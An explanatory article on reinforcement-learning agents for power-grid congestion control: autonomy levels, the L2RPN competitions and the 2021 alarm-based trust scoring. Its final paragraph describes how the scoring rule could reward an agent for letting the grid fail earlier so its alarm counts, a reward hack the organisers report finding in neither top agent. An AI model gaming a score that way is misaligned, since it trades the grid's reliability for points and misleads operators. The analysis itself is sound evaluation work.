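# Assisting operators or acting alone: AI agents in electricity grid control rooms

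## What operators do in a grid control room, and what an agent could do there

An electricity transmission grid carries power at high voltage from power stations to the substations that feed towns and factories. A system operator, such as RTE in France or TenneT in the Netherlands and Germany, runs the grid, and its staff monitor it from a control room day and night. Since the late 2010s, researchers have trained software agents to do part of this work by detecting when a line carries too much current, or soon will, and choosing a change that relieves it. An autonomous agent makes the change without human approval, while a recommender proposes one or more changes to a control room operator, who decides.

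### The operator's task

*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) describes three limits that the operator, or dispatcher, must respect at every moment. Voltage has to stay within a set range. Generation has to match consumption, and the frequency of the current (50 hertz in Europe, 60 in North America) shows whether it does. No line or transformer may carry more than its thermal limit.

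The agents in this field work almost entirely on the thermal limit. The heat produced in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so ten per cent more current produces about 21 per cent more heat. A hot line expands and sags, and if it sags far enough, current can jump to the ground or an object below. Kelly and colleagues give this as the cause of the North American blackout of 2003. Engineers call a line congested when it carries more current than its thermal limit allows, or would do so after a fault.

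Power spreads over all the available paths in a grid, with more flowing along those of lower resistance, so nobody can send it down a chosen line. When one line drops out, its share moves to the others. This may push another line over its limit and disconnect it, leaving the remaining lines to carry even more. Most of an operator's skill goes into preventing this sequence from starting.

Much of the work therefore happens ahead of time. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes the routine as researchers at RTE see it. Day-ahead planning gives the operator the expected trends and some actions to consider if problems arise. During the day, forecasts in five-minute steps cover the next few hours. An operator who expects a problem mostly looks for a solution by hand, entering a possible action in a simulation tool, checking the flows and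 trying another. Operators use experience to choose which actions to try first. That experience is specific to their part of the grid, and learning a different part can take months.

All this planning follows the N-1 security rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element on a given list, usually all lines and transformers. System operators interpret this rule differently. *Opponent Modeling*, a page in the documentation for Grid2Op, the simulator on which many of the agents train, gives a strict version in which every line must stay within its limit after the loss without any corrective action. A looser version allows a brief overload if a quick corrective action, such as opening a switch, brings the grid back within its limits. The looser version is harder to satisfy over several hours, because a battery that can relieve an overload at any single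 moment may run out before repairs are finished.

When the operator has to act depends on which version applies and how quickly the remedy takes effect. Switching is quick, but a power station can take hours to start, so an operator who may need one must call on it before anything goes wrong.

### One congestion case

In an invented example, wind farms in the north of a region supply a city in the south over two main lines, A and B, and several weaker routes. Line A carries 400 megawatts, and line B carries 450 against a limit of 600. The day-ahead study showed that B would stay just under its limit if A were lost, but by mid-afternoon the wind is stronger than forecast and that result no longer holds.

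Lightning strikes line A, and protection equipment disconnects it in a fraction of a second. Line A was carrying 400 megawatts, of which 250 move to line B and the rest to the weaker routes. Line B now carries 700 megawatts, or 117 per cent of its limit. A line can withstand an overload for a short time, so the operator has a few minutes to find a remedial action, which is any change that prevents or relieves congestion.

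The cheapest option is a topology action, which switches a line or rearranges the connections inside a substation. A substation contains busbars, heavy conductors to which lines, generators and loads connect. Normally the busbars are coupled and the substation behaves as a single node. If the operator uncouples them and divides the connected elements between them, the substation becomes two nodes and the flows around it change. Here, splitting the substation at the southern end of B shifts 120 megawatts onto the weaker routes and reduces the flow on B to 580 megawatts, just under its limit, at almost no cost. The operator still has to simulate the split first, because the extra power could overload one of the weaker routes.

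In redispatch, the system operator changes the flows by paying a power station in the north to produce less and one near the city to produce more. If each megawatt shifted this way takes half a megawatt off line B, removing B's excess of 100 megawatts requires a shift of 200. This costs money because a more expensive plant replaces a cheaper one, and it helps in time only if the plant near the city is already running. In curtailment, the system operator orders the wind farms to cut their output. This wastes energy that needs no fuel, and other plants must make up the difference. The operator can also disconnect customers, which Kelly and colleagues rank as the most costly remedy.

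Suppose the operator splits the substation. This brings line B back within its limit, but line A may be out for hours, and the N-1 rule still applies to the weakened grid. The operator now has to work out what would happen if the grid lost another component, and may well order redispatch too.

### Why the cheap remedy is hard to find

Topology actions cost little, but van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) call them underused in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, and point to the number of possible configurations as a reason. Each element at a substation can connect to either of two busbars, so a substation with N elements has 2^N possible assignments (*Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Many of these are duplicates or useless, because swapping the two busbars changes nothing electrically, and a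 busbar that holds generators or loads but no line is cut off from the grid.

*PowRL* (Chauhan, Baranwal and Basumatary, 2022), a paper on an agent of that name, gives the number of remaining layouts at a substation as 2^(N−1) − 2^M + 1, where N is the number of lines, generators and loads connected there and M is the number of generators and loads. The paper's test grid has 36 substations, 59 lines and 22 generators. One substation joins twelve lines, four generators and one load, so N is 17, M is 5, and the formula gives 65,505 layouts for that substation.

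That one substation accounts for most of the discrete actions available on the grid. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) puts the total at more than 70,000, while van der Sar and colleagues give about 65,000 for the same grid in an earlier competition. Simulating all 70,000 would take an operator more than 19 hours, assuming one second per simulation. These totals count only single moves. When layouts at several substations are combined, even a grid of 14 substations has over 23 million possible topologies, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023).

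Conventional optimisation software does not remove the difficulty, because the problem with all layouts included is non-convex and NP-hard (no known method solves every large case in reasonable time). Many published methods simplify the physics or allow splits at only a few substations. Intuition is also unreliable, since a split can change flows in unexpected places. Operators therefore reuse the few switching actions that worked before, which is sensible on a familiar grid but less so when wind and solar output keep changing the pattern of flows.

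Agents face the same number of possible actions, and their designers usually shorten the list before training. Chauhan and colleagues ran extensive simulations to find the 240 topology actions with the most effect, and their agent chooses only among those. The thousands of discarded actions may include the layout that would rescue an unusual situation. Van der Sar and colleagues report that one competition team kept the full list for this reason, but cut it to 2,000 actions in its next entry.

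### Reinforcement learning and the simulator

Most of these agents learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives a description of its environment (the state) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions, now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The designer chooses the reward. In PowRL it depends on ρ, the load on the most heavily loaded line divided by that line's limit. The agent earns 2 − ρ per step while ρ is below 0.95 and 2 − 2ρ otherwise. It also gains 500 for reaching the end of the run and loses 300 if the run ends early. If line B is the most heavily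 loaded line throughout the congestion case, the agent earns about −0.33 per step during the overload and about +0.07 with the substation split. Training adjusts the policy in response to such differences over very many simulated hours.

Nobody can let an untrained program experiment on a live grid, so researchers use a simulator, usually Grid2Op, an open-source package begun at RTE. The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions have used it since 2020. It advances in five-minute steps, and a run in the main 2020 competition lasted a week, or 2,016 steps. At each step the agent observes the whole grid, including the flow on every line, production and consumption at every node, and which lines are out and for how long. It does not know future demand or the next fault. Before committing to an action, however, it can call a simulate function to estimate the action's effect on the current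 state, much as an operator tries out an idea in the study tool. Marot and colleagues found that all ten leading teams on each track of the 2020 competition used this function.

Several of the simulator's rules imitate the constraints of real equipment. By default, the agent may change one substation and one line per step, and must then wait before changing the same element again. The simulator disconnects a line that stays overloaded too long, or immediately if the overload is extreme. It also handles voltage and the balance between generation and load, so the agent does only part of the operator's job. In practice, many agents do nothing until a line nears its limit.

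Faults in the simulation come from the opponent, which disconnects lines to test the agent. In one configuration for the 2020 competition, it could disconnect one of ten lines at most once a day, for four hours each time. This is a milder test than the N-1 rule it stands in for, which requires an operator to be ready for the loss of any listed element at any time. Grid2Op's developers write that an ideal opponent would always find the worst line to cut, but that they used rules of thumb because such an opponent is very hard to build.

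The simulator ends a run early, in "game over", when the grid no longer meets demand. This happens if a load or a generator loses its connection, if part of the grid becomes isolated, or if the power-flow equations have no solution. If the agent did nothing in the congestion case, line B would disconnect after a few steps and its 700 megawatts would shift to routes too weak to carry them. An agent that finds the split in time continues the run. Competition scores reward survival and low operating cost. The developers describe Grid2Op as a research testbed that nobody has tried in production.

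### Who does what

An agent that can find the split could have any of several roles in the control room. The table applies six of them to the congestion case. Its last column gives the nearest level on a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. The scale runs from 1, where the computer offers no help with the decision, to 10, where it ignores the human.

| The agent | In the congestion case | The operator | Level |
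|---|---|---|---|
| informs | shows that A is out and B is at 117 per cent | finds the remedy and carries it out | 1 |
| warns | signals, before the lightning, that it could not cope with the loss of A | prepares a remedy or orders redispatch early | 1 |
| proposes several options | lists the split, the redispatch and the curtailment, with the cost and the resulting load on B | picks one, or something else | 2–3 |
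| proposes one option | recommends the split | accepts or rejects it | 4–5 |
| acts unless vetoed | announces the split and carries it out two minutes later | can stop it within that time | 6 |
| acts alone | splits the substation at once | learns of it afterwards, if at all | 7–10 |

Informing and warning both sit at level 1 because the scale measures only help with the decision, not with the steps before it. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) addressed this by dividing a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and setting the degree of automation separately for each. A program that simulates thousands of layouts and then waits for the operator's approval is highly automated in analysis and hardly at all in execution, a difference that a single number would hide.

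In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the ladder, arguing that a one-dimensional scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He draws the two as separate axes so that a design can aim for high levels of both. Marot and colleagues, in their paper on an assistant, make a similar objection to a scale from urban rail that runs from manual driving to unattended trains. They place their assistant closest to the semi-automatic grade, but argue that the scale leads towards full autonomy and leaves out teamwork among operators.

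A paper's label for its agent may not match the agent's place in the table. Chauhan and colleagues call PowRL a recommender system, but in their simulations it carries out its own choices because there is no operator to ask. The organisers of the 2020 competition also expected agents used in industry to make recommendations, but they ranked agents that acted alone.

Moving an agent up or down the table can take very little programming. The same network that splits the substation could display the split as a suggestion, or start a countdown. The difference for the operator is large. An operator with two minutes can easily press a stop button, but may not have time to simulate the split, check the weaker routes and decide whether to press it.

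## The arguments for assistants and for autonomous agents

The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions began with agents that act alone. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) describes the first round, held in 2019 on a grid of 14 substations. An agent could switch lines and rearrange substations but could not redispatch generators. A line that stayed overloaded for two five-minute steps disconnected, and any cascade that followed ended the run with a score of zero. The organisers left out line faults and maintenance, which would mostly have made the task impossible on such a small grid.

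Agents that kept the grid running earned points for spare capacity. Each line contributed 1 − (1 − m)² points at each step, where m is the unused fraction of the line's limit. Reducing the load on a line from 90 to 80 per cent of its limit therefore added 0.17 points, while reducing it from 50 to 40 per cent added only 0.09.

Three teams finished all ten test scenarios, which lasted between one and three days. When the organisers later ran some of the agents on month-long scenarios, two that had finished every test failed 5 and 11 times. In one of these, a neural network suggested actions, and expert rules checked them in the simulator and chose one. Marot and colleagues call this design "closer to an assistant", although the network was assisting other software rather than a human operator.

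### The "super-human" morning of 2020

The main 2020 competition was harder. One track used 36 substations and an opponent that disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. The other used the full 118-substation grid and tested agents on generation mixes that had not appeared in training. Marot and colleagues explain in their retrospective that each score was an average over 24 separate weeks. For each week, an agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as an agent that does nothing, and 80 for finishing the week, with up to 20 more points for lowering the operating cost. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu, with no background in power systems, won both tracks with scores of 59.26 and 51.06, though no team earned any of the points for cost.

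The track with an opponent had 24 weeks, nine of which no agent finished. The organisers reviewed these nine and judged that four looked solvable with topology actions alone and three would have needed redispatch as well. The last two looked nearly impossible with the actions the competition allowed, so an operator with the same tools would presumably have failed too.

The retrospective's claim of "super-human" performance comes from one morning in one of these weeks. At 6 a.m. the opponent cut a very high voltage line that supplied much of the demand in one corner of the grid. The power moved to smaller lines, some of which overloaded, and demand kept rising until 10 a.m. Over those four hours the Baidu agent made 20 changes across seven substations, some in combined sequences of three to five, and it was the only agent to keep the grid running. Marot and colleagues consider some of these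 sequences super-human because operators find combinations of more than three actions hard to study. They do not report testing operators on the same scenario.

The agent then failed to keep the grid running after the opponent's next attack. The organisers think a human could most probably have handled that attack, though nobody tested this either. If both judgements are right, people and agents fail in different situations, which is a good reason to pair them. Marot and colleagues conclude that the agent would be better as an assistant than in sole charge of a network, and they made trust between operators and agents the subject of the next competition.

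### What autonomous agents achieve now

In 2022, the best agents still failed more than 30 per cent of the competition scenarios, according to *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* (Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues, 2022), a paper from TenneT, RTE and Delft University of Technology.

A more recent result is much better, though on an easier test. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) returned to the 14-substation grid with an agent modelled on AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by searching ahead. When a line passes 98 per cent of its limit, the agent simulates different sequences of actions and follows the one in which the grid survives longest. On average, it survived 98.43 per cent of a 28-day run, compared with 10.5 per cent for an agent that did nothing. The 98.43 per cent figure is the mean of the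 best performance from each of four training runs, and it does not show how many of the 28-day runs ended in a blackout.

Zetto and colleagues describe no opponent, and adding one can make an agent fail far more often. On the same grid, the best-configured agent that van der Sar and colleagues trained and tested without an opponent finished 94 per cent of its runs, while the best-configured one trained and tested with an opponent finished none and survived 8.65 per cent of the steps. Neither did better than a "greedy" agent, which simulates every available action and takes the one with the best immediate effect. The opponent may be unreasonably harsh, since other researchers had found that losing certain lines makes this small grid almost impossible to run.

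Zetto and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is not enough by itself. Their agent also follows fixed rules, such as reconnecting lines when possible and restoring the original layout once the grid is safe. They suggest that the search and the rules may matter more than what the neural network has learned.

### RTE's design for an assistant

In their 2020 paper on an assistant for operators, Marot and colleagues start by describing the control room. Operators watch dozens of screens. Each application raises its own alarms, and operators have to work out for themselves which alarms are related and which matter most. In the version published in 2022, they write that this was manageable with up to about ten applications. They define an assistant as an agent that helps with some of a user's daily tasks, making the work more efficient while developing the user's skills.

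The design has two main parts. The first is "hypervision", a single interface built around tasks instead of alarms. In the congestion case, an operator today might find the overload in one window, the wind forecast in another and the list of outages in a third. Hypervision would show the operator one task, relieving line B, with the relevant information and possible actions. The interface would also share tasks among the operators in the room.

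The second part is a two-way exchange. The assistant gives warnings and recommendations, and the operator can question them, explore alternatives and correct the assistant's assessment of the situation. Marot and colleagues think this is necessary because an assistant can misread the operator's intentions or interpret the state of the grid differently from the operator.

Marot and colleagues base the division of work between the operator and the AI on a psychological theory that separates fast intuition from slow reasoning. Experienced operators decide mostly by intuition, which is quick but can make them overconfident or too attached to the first piece of information they see. New operators reason everything through and may run out of time. Marot and colleagues compare a neural network to intuition because it can learn from a large amount of past data and propose an action at once but cannot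 reason about causes. They would therefore use it to extend the operator's intuition and leave the reasoning and final decision to the operator.

Part of this comparison is now out of date, because the agent built by Zetto and colleagues compares sequences of future actions before it chooses, which is some of the deliberation that the 2020 paper assigned to people. The paper's figures for the benefits are aims rather than findings. Marot and colleagues hope that operating costs will rise by a few per cent instead of doubling, and that at least twice as much of the grid's flexibility will be used as operators use today.

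### Speed

One argument for letting an agent act alone is that people are too slow to stop a cascade. Once several lines have disconnected, others may follow within seconds, which is too little time to read, check and approve a recommendation. However, agents trained on five-minute steps could not stop a cascade either, and system operators leave events this fast to protection equipment and simpler automatic controllers. The agents are useful earlier, when a line is overloaded but still in service.

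At that stage, finding a remedy takes much longer than approving one. Viebahn and colleagues describe a TenneT study of part of the 110-kilovolt grid in the north of the Netherlands, where new solar parks will overload lines and there are few options for redispatch. The study allowed changes at only seven substations. At one second per simulation, checking the roughly 200 layouts that change one substation would take about three minutes. Checking the roughly 15,000 that change two would take about four hours, and the roughly 600,000 that change three would take about a week.

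For one simulated day in the near future, a greedy agent reduced the overloads but could not remove them all. A reinforcement learning agent found several ways to remove them all, each changing two or three substations. An operator could compare these solutions and choose one, so the study supports a recommender as much as an autonomous agent.

Van der Sar and colleagues' best-configured agents choose an action in under four milliseconds. If an operator then needed three minutes to check the proposal and one minute to carry it out, the total would be well within the ten minutes that the 2019 rules allowed before an overloaded line disconnected. Approval is too slow only when checking and switching take longer than the line can withstand the overload.

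A sequence of actions is harder to approve than a single action. At one substation change per step, a sequence of five takes at least 20 minutes and leaves the operator about five minutes to check each change. But the first change may look pointless or harmful to someone who does not understand the other four. An operator who approves two changes and refuses the third may leave the grid in a layout that nobody intended. Researchers could test this by giving operators recommendations of one, three and five steps on recorded cases, then measuring how long operators take to judge each recommendation and how often they judge it correctly.

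### Competence

The argument for assistants from reliability is that the agents still fail too often to work unsupervised. Viebahn and colleagues want an agent to perform well in every case and not just on average, because rare failures of a power system can do enormous harm. One method they describe trains the agent on conditional value at risk, the average result over the worst cases only:

CVaR_α = E[R | R ≤ q_α]

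Here R is the score and q_α is the score at or below which the worst fraction α of runs fall. Suppose agent A scores 90 in 95 per cent of weeks and −100 in the rest, while agent B scores 75 every week. A has the higher mean, 80.5 against 75, and would win a competition that ranks agents by average score. But over the worst five per cent of weeks, A averages −100 and B averages 75.

An agent's unreliability is a reason to add an operator only if the operator notices the agent's errors. Suppose an agent chooses wrongly in 10 cases out of 100, and an operator catches half of these and finds a better action. That leaves five failures. If the operator also rejects one in 20 of the 90 good proposals and chooses a wrong action instead, that adds 4.5 failures. The pair then fails 9.5 times in 100, which is hardly better than the agent alone. The value of human approval depends on these two rates,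 and simulations without operators cannot measure either.

Viebahn and colleagues point out that a simulator can differ from the real grid. Operators may also, therefore, know things that the agent's model leaves out, for example, that a certain switch sticks in cold weather or that a neighbouring control room has just telephoned about an outage.

The 2020 competitions give some idea of how badly an agent can do in conditions it wasn't trained for. An earlier Baidu agent, trained without an opponent, scored 58 in a competition without one and 19 in a competition with one. The later winner, trained with an opponent, scored 71 without one and 61 with one in the same two competitions, Marot and colleagues report.

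Some of the operators' local knowledge, such as which switches to avoid, could go into the agent's data. This is a practical reason for the two-way exchange in RTE's design, because operators who cannot tell the agent what they know can use their knowledge only to reject its proposals. An experiment could give operators a relevant fact that is missing from the agent's data and count how often they use it to correct a recommendation.

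Trust is a weaker argument for assistants than it first appears, because a recommender depends more on operators' trust than an autonomous agent does. Operators can ignore a recommender's advice. Viebahn and colleagues write that operators need reassurance about an agent's intentions and some insight into when it fails. The organisers of the 2021 competition later divided trust into credibility, reliability and intimacy. Too much trust is also dangerous, since operators who believe every recommendation will approve the bad ones too. A useful experiment would therefore check whether explanations make operators better at telling good advice from bad, not just more willing to accept it.

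Another argument for autonomy is that people have difficulty supervising automated systems. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper on industrial control that used power networks as an introductory example. Automation takes over routine work and leaves people with the tasks that designers could not automate, which are often the hardest. People also have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails, but their skills fade without practice and they find it hard to stay attentive when almost nothing happens. When they take over, they may not know how the process reached its current state. Researchers now call this loss of awareness and skill the out-of-the-loop problem. Marot and colleagues conclude from Bainbridge's work that operators of an automated system need to be more skilled than before, and have a lighter workload,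 to handle the most difficult situations.

This is a strong argument against an agent that runs the grid while an operator watches. It supports full autonomy only if the agent can also handle rare cases, but the Baidu agent lost the grid soon after its best performance. A recommender can cause the same problem if operators accept its advice for months and stop working out remedies themselves. Marot and colleagues count over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks for control rooms, and they want operators to keep solving problems by hand and training regularly. A day in a training simulator could show whether operators notice a failing agent. Measuring the loss of skill would take months, with one group of operators working with the agent and another without it before both groups had to manage alone.

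### Responsibility

Marot and colleagues argue that a system as critical as the power grid needs someone responsible and accountable, and that only humans can reasonably fill this role today. Viebahn and colleagues add that operators in such a heavily regulated industry must be able to justify their actions. They want explanations from the agent before an unexpected action and after one that turns out to be wrong. European law will also require human oversight.

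The objection to assistants is that approval can become a formality. An operator who has a few minutes to act, one recommendation on the screen and an agent that has been right for weeks will find it easiest to approve. The operator is then responsible for a decision they had little opportunity to judge, and the agent has in practice decided alone. If the agent offers several options with their costs and effects, the operator has more to judge but also needs more time.

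Researchers could test how often operators approve faulty recommendations by inserting some into a simulator exercise. If operators approved nearly all of them, requiring human approval would add delay and give little protection. Whatever the result, system operators, regulators and courts would still have to decide who should be held responsible for a mistake.

A person or company can be accountable for an action without a human approving it each time. Protection equipment disconnects lines without anyone's approval, and the system operator still answers for how its engineers set that equipment. A company could similarly let an agent carry out a short list of tested actions and require approval for everything else. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can calculate in advance when protection will disconnect a line, but cannot yet calculate which of hundreds of layouts a neural network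 will choose. Marot and colleagues nevertheless accept that some tasks could eventually run automatically, provided operators remain responsible for the system as a whole. Viebahn and colleagues also look beyond advice to what they call hybrid intelligence, in which operators and agents control the grid together.

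## The 2021 competition: agents that warn before they fail

In 2021 the Learning to Run a Power Network competition still required agents to keep the grid running, but they now also had to warn the operator when they were about to fail. The competition took place at ICAPS, a conference on automated planning. The call for entrants, *Learning to Run a Power Network with Trust*, presented it as a step towards an assistant for operators, who would remain responsible for the grid.

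Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022) reason in *Learning to run a power network with trust* that even an unreliable agent could be useful if operators knew when to take over from it, and that they would then no longer have to watch it constantly.

An agent can express doubt by attaching a confidence level to every action, but the operator then has to keep reading those levels. It can also raise an alarm only when its confidence is low, as some automated cars do when they need the driver to take over. The organisers chose alarms. They divided the grid into three areas, and each alarm had to indicate where the trouble was. Alarms had no effect on the simulation, and the agent carried on alone until the week ended or the grid failed.

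### A model of trust and the rules based on it

The organisers borrowed their model of trust from Charles Green's "Trust Equation" in the business book *The Trusted Advisor*. The equation makes trust depend on credibility, reliability and intimacy. In *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations*, a talk about the competition, Marot (2022) explained which rule represented each factor.

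| Part of trust | Meaning for an agent | Rule in the competition |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | it is transparent and explains its actions | an alarm earns more if its timing and area are right |
| Reliability | it acts consistently in similar situations and knows its limits | the score combines operating performance with warnings before failure |
| Intimacy | its relationship with the operator grows through the right amount of relevant contact | every alarm uses up some of the operator's attention budget |

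The rules are much narrower than the definitions. They reduce an explanation to the name of an area, and none of them checks whether the agent acts consistently. They simplify intimacy the most. In the model, a relevant warning improves the relationship, an irrelevant one harms it, and a failure without warning harms it badly if the operator had attention to spare. In the competition, a useful alarm uses as much attention as a useless one.

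### The grid and its opponent

The competition reused the 36-substation grid from 2020, with renewable sources now supplying up to 20 per cent of the energy. CodaLab's *L2RPN ICAPS 2021*, the official competition page, lists a total reward of $13,000. From late July, teams could test their agents on one set of scenarios. In October, the organisers ran each team's last successful entry once on a private set of 24 week-long scenarios.

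The opponent was harder to predict than in 2020. It still attacked one line at a time from the same list of ten, but at random moments, about once a day on average. An attack lasted between two and eight hours instead of always four. The opponent was more likely to attack heavily loaded lines, although it attacked no line more than four times as often as any other. The timing and length of the attacks were the same for every agent, but the lines attacked could differ, because each agent's earlier actions affected which lines were heavily loaded.

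### The attention budget

A single number, α, represented how much attention the operator had available. A day has 288 five-minute steps, and at each step the number changed as follows:

α(t+1) = α(t) − 1 if the agent raised an alarm

α(t+1) = α(t) + 1.5/288 otherwise, up to a maximum of 3

The agent could raise an alarm only if the budget was at least 1. Starting from a full budget, it could raise three alarms in a row and then had to wait about 16 hours for another. Over a longer period, it could average 1.5 alarms a day, which was enough to raise one alarm per attack but not to repeat it throughout each attack.

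### How an alarm earned points

A week that the agent survived earned an alarm score of 100, however many alarms it had raised. If the grid failed, the score depended on how many minutes earlier the alarm had come (L) and whether it named the right area:

A = 100 × (1 − ((L − 35)/25)²) × F

F is 1 if the alarm names the right area and 2/3 otherwise. In Grid2Op's code, an area is right if it contains one of the first lines to disconnect in the cascade. An alarm that names several areas earns no credit for location.

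The formula applied to alarms raised between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. Marot and colleagues considered later alarms useless because the operator would have no time to study the problem, and earlier ones not selective enough. If an agent raised several valid alarms, only the best one counted. If it raised none, A was −200.

The week's total was 0.3A + 0.7O, where O is the operating score, from −100 to 100. Grid2Op's scoring code uses the same weights and takes the operating score from the 2020 competition.

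In a variation of the invented congestion case, an agent finds no remedy for line B, and the city loses its supply at 16:00. The agent raises an alarm at 15:40 but names the northern area, although the first lines to disconnect are in the south. L is 20, so A = 100 × (1 − (15/25)²) × 2/3 = 42.7. If the operating score for the week is 30, the total is 12.8 + 21 = 33.8. Naming the right area would raise the total to 40.2, and naming it at 15:25 would raise the total to 51. With no alarm, the total would be −39.

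An alarm raised too early can leave the agent without enough budget to raise another before the failure. Suppose the agent had a budget of 1.4 and raised its alarm at 14:50, 70 minutes before the failure and too early to count. It would have had 0.4 left and needed almost ten hours to recover enough for another alarm. The week's total would again have been −39.

A perfect alarm therefore raised the week's total by 90 points compared with no valid alarm. Under the 2020 operating score, an agent gained 56 points by finishing a week instead of lasting only as long as an agent that does nothing. Teams had good reason to work on their alarms as well as their control of the grid.

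### The formula in print and the formula in use

Marot and colleagues print a different timing formula, 1 − |L − 35|/25, in which the score falls in a straight line on either side of 35 minutes. The same formula appears in the preprint of the same title (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021). But it does not fit the scores they published for the top two agents' best alarm in each failed week. The table below compares those scores with both formulas.

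| Minutes before failure | Linear: right area / wrong area | Quadratic: right area / wrong area | Published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 / 13.3 | 36 / 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 40 / 26.7 | 64 / 42.7 | 42.7, 42.7 |
| 35 | 100 / 66.7 | 100 / 66.7 | 66.7, 100 |
| 40 | 80 / 53.3 | 96 / 64 | 64, 64 |
| 45 | 60 / 40 | 84 / 56 | 56, 56 |

The quadratic formula is correct. It matches all nine scores, while the linear one matches only the two for alarms at exactly 35 minutes, where the formulas agree. Grid2Op's alarm code also squares the timing error.

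The printed rule's window includes alarms raised exactly 10 or 60 minutes before the failure, but either formula gives these a timing score of zero. The code treats a timing score of zero as if the agent had raised no alarm and applies the full penalty. Since the simulation runs in five-minute steps, a valid alarm in practice came between 15 and 55 minutes before the failure.

The top two agents failed seven times between them without raising a valid alarm. In six of these failures, the best alarm came exactly 10 minutes ahead. An alarm five minutes earlier would have earned at least 24 points instead of −200.

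Attacks on power lines probably explain why so many alarms came at 10 minutes. An attack overloads a line, the agent finds no remedy and raises an alarm, and protection equipment disconnects the overloaded line two or three steps later. Marot and colleagues report that these failures often came right after an attack on a high-voltage line. An agent that waits for the overload has little chance of warning in time. To earn points in such a week, an agent would have to recognise before the attack that it could not cope with losing the line.

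### Results

The competition attracted 100 participants. The preprint gives the final scores of the top five teams.

| Team | Total | Operating score | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
| SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
| maze-rl | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 |
| IndigoSix | 33.75 | 45.57 | 6.17 |
| lujixiang | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 |

Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina each survived 16 of the 24 weeks, and seven of each team's eight failures came in the same weeks. Xd_silly gave a valid alarm before five of its failures and SupremaciaChina before four. Alarms account for 6.2 points of the 9.8-point gap between the two teams.

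An alarm score reflects survival as well as warning, because each week survived adds 100 to the sum. An agent that survived 16 weeks and never raised an alarm would average 0. The published details of each failure imply averages of 55.4 for Xd_silly and 41.1 for SupremaciaChina, somewhat higher than their scores in the ranking. Marot and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it does not change the order of the two teams.

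Only one of the nine valid alarms, raised by Xd_silly, received full credit for identifying the area of the problem. The other eight named the wrong area or more than one. Picking one of the three areas at random would be right about three times in nine, so there is no sign that either agent could predict where the grid would fail. Nine alarms are too few to show that the agents did worse than chance, since random guessing would get at most one right about 14 per cent of the time.

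Most alarms were not followed by a failure within the hour. Xd_silly raised an average of 0.63 alarms a day over about 132 simulated days, and SupremaciaChina 0.78 a day over about 136, which implies totals of roughly 80 and 105. About one in 17 of Xd_silly's alarms and one in 26 of SupremaciaChina's were followed by a failure in that time. These are estimates, and the true rates may be slightly better because the published results list only the best alarm before each failure. Some of the other alarms may also have been sensible, for instance if the agent was in real difficulty but recovered.

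### How the best agents decided to warn

None of the winning teams published a paper, as far as van der Sar and colleagues know, so the descriptions come from the organisers and the survey.

Xd_silly used a neural network to quickly estimate how an action would change the spare capacity on each line. It used these estimates to search for sequences of up to four actions, then checked the most promising sequences in the simulator. If topology actions were not enough, it tried redispatch, and as a last resort it considered disconnecting lines. It raised an alarm only if it found no sequence that would clear an overload, and then waited at least three steps before raising another.

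SupremaciaChina relied on expert rules and simulation, and chose from a short list of actions much as a greedy agent does. Its alarm rules checked for overloads and disconnected lines, and kept alarms at least five steps apart. The team also trained a model to estimate how appropriate an alarm would be, and the agent could raise one if the estimate exceeded 70 per cent. Combining this model with the rules improved the alarm score by a few points on validation scenarios.

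SupremaciaChina reacted to most overloads, including ones it could clear, and its attention budget was below 1 for 10 per cent of the time. During those periods it could not raise an alarm. Xd_silly's budget was below 1 for only 1.5 per cent of the time.

The third team, maze-rl, used an AlphaZero-style search both to choose actions and to recognise critical situations early. Its alarm score was slightly lower than SupremaciaChina's, even though looking ahead might seem ideal for predicting failure.

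The two leading agents, SupremaciaChina and Xd_silly, handled one January week differently. At the beginning, SupremaciaChina raised two alarms and Xd_silly raised one. On the third day, SupremaciaChina raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the grid failed, which was too early to count, and then ran out of budget. It made a long series of changes that took the grid far from its normal layout, and Marot and colleagues doubt that the agent "knew" where these were leading. Xd_silly got through the same period with four actions. It failed 95 minutes before the end of the week, but still had enough budget to raise an alarm 20 minutes beforehand.

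A well-timed alarm was not always a sign of foresight. In two other weeks, both agents raised their last alarm between 35 and 45 minutes before the failure. Marot and colleagues see some evidence of planning here, but add that the agents had run out of budget and would probably have raised another alarm if they could. Xd_silly's search covered only four steps, or 20 minutes, so it could not have foreseen a collapse 35 minutes away. More probably, the agent found an overload it could not clear, and the grid happened to last long enough for the alarm to count.

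The scoring rule could also reward an agent for letting the grid fail sooner. If SupremaciaChina had let the grid fail 40 minutes earlier in that January week, its last alarm would have come exactly 35 minutes ahead and earned at least 66.7 instead of −200. The week's total would have risen by about 80 points, minus a small loss for the shorter run. The organisers looked for agents that deliberately let the grid fail so that an earlier alarm would count, and found none among the top two.

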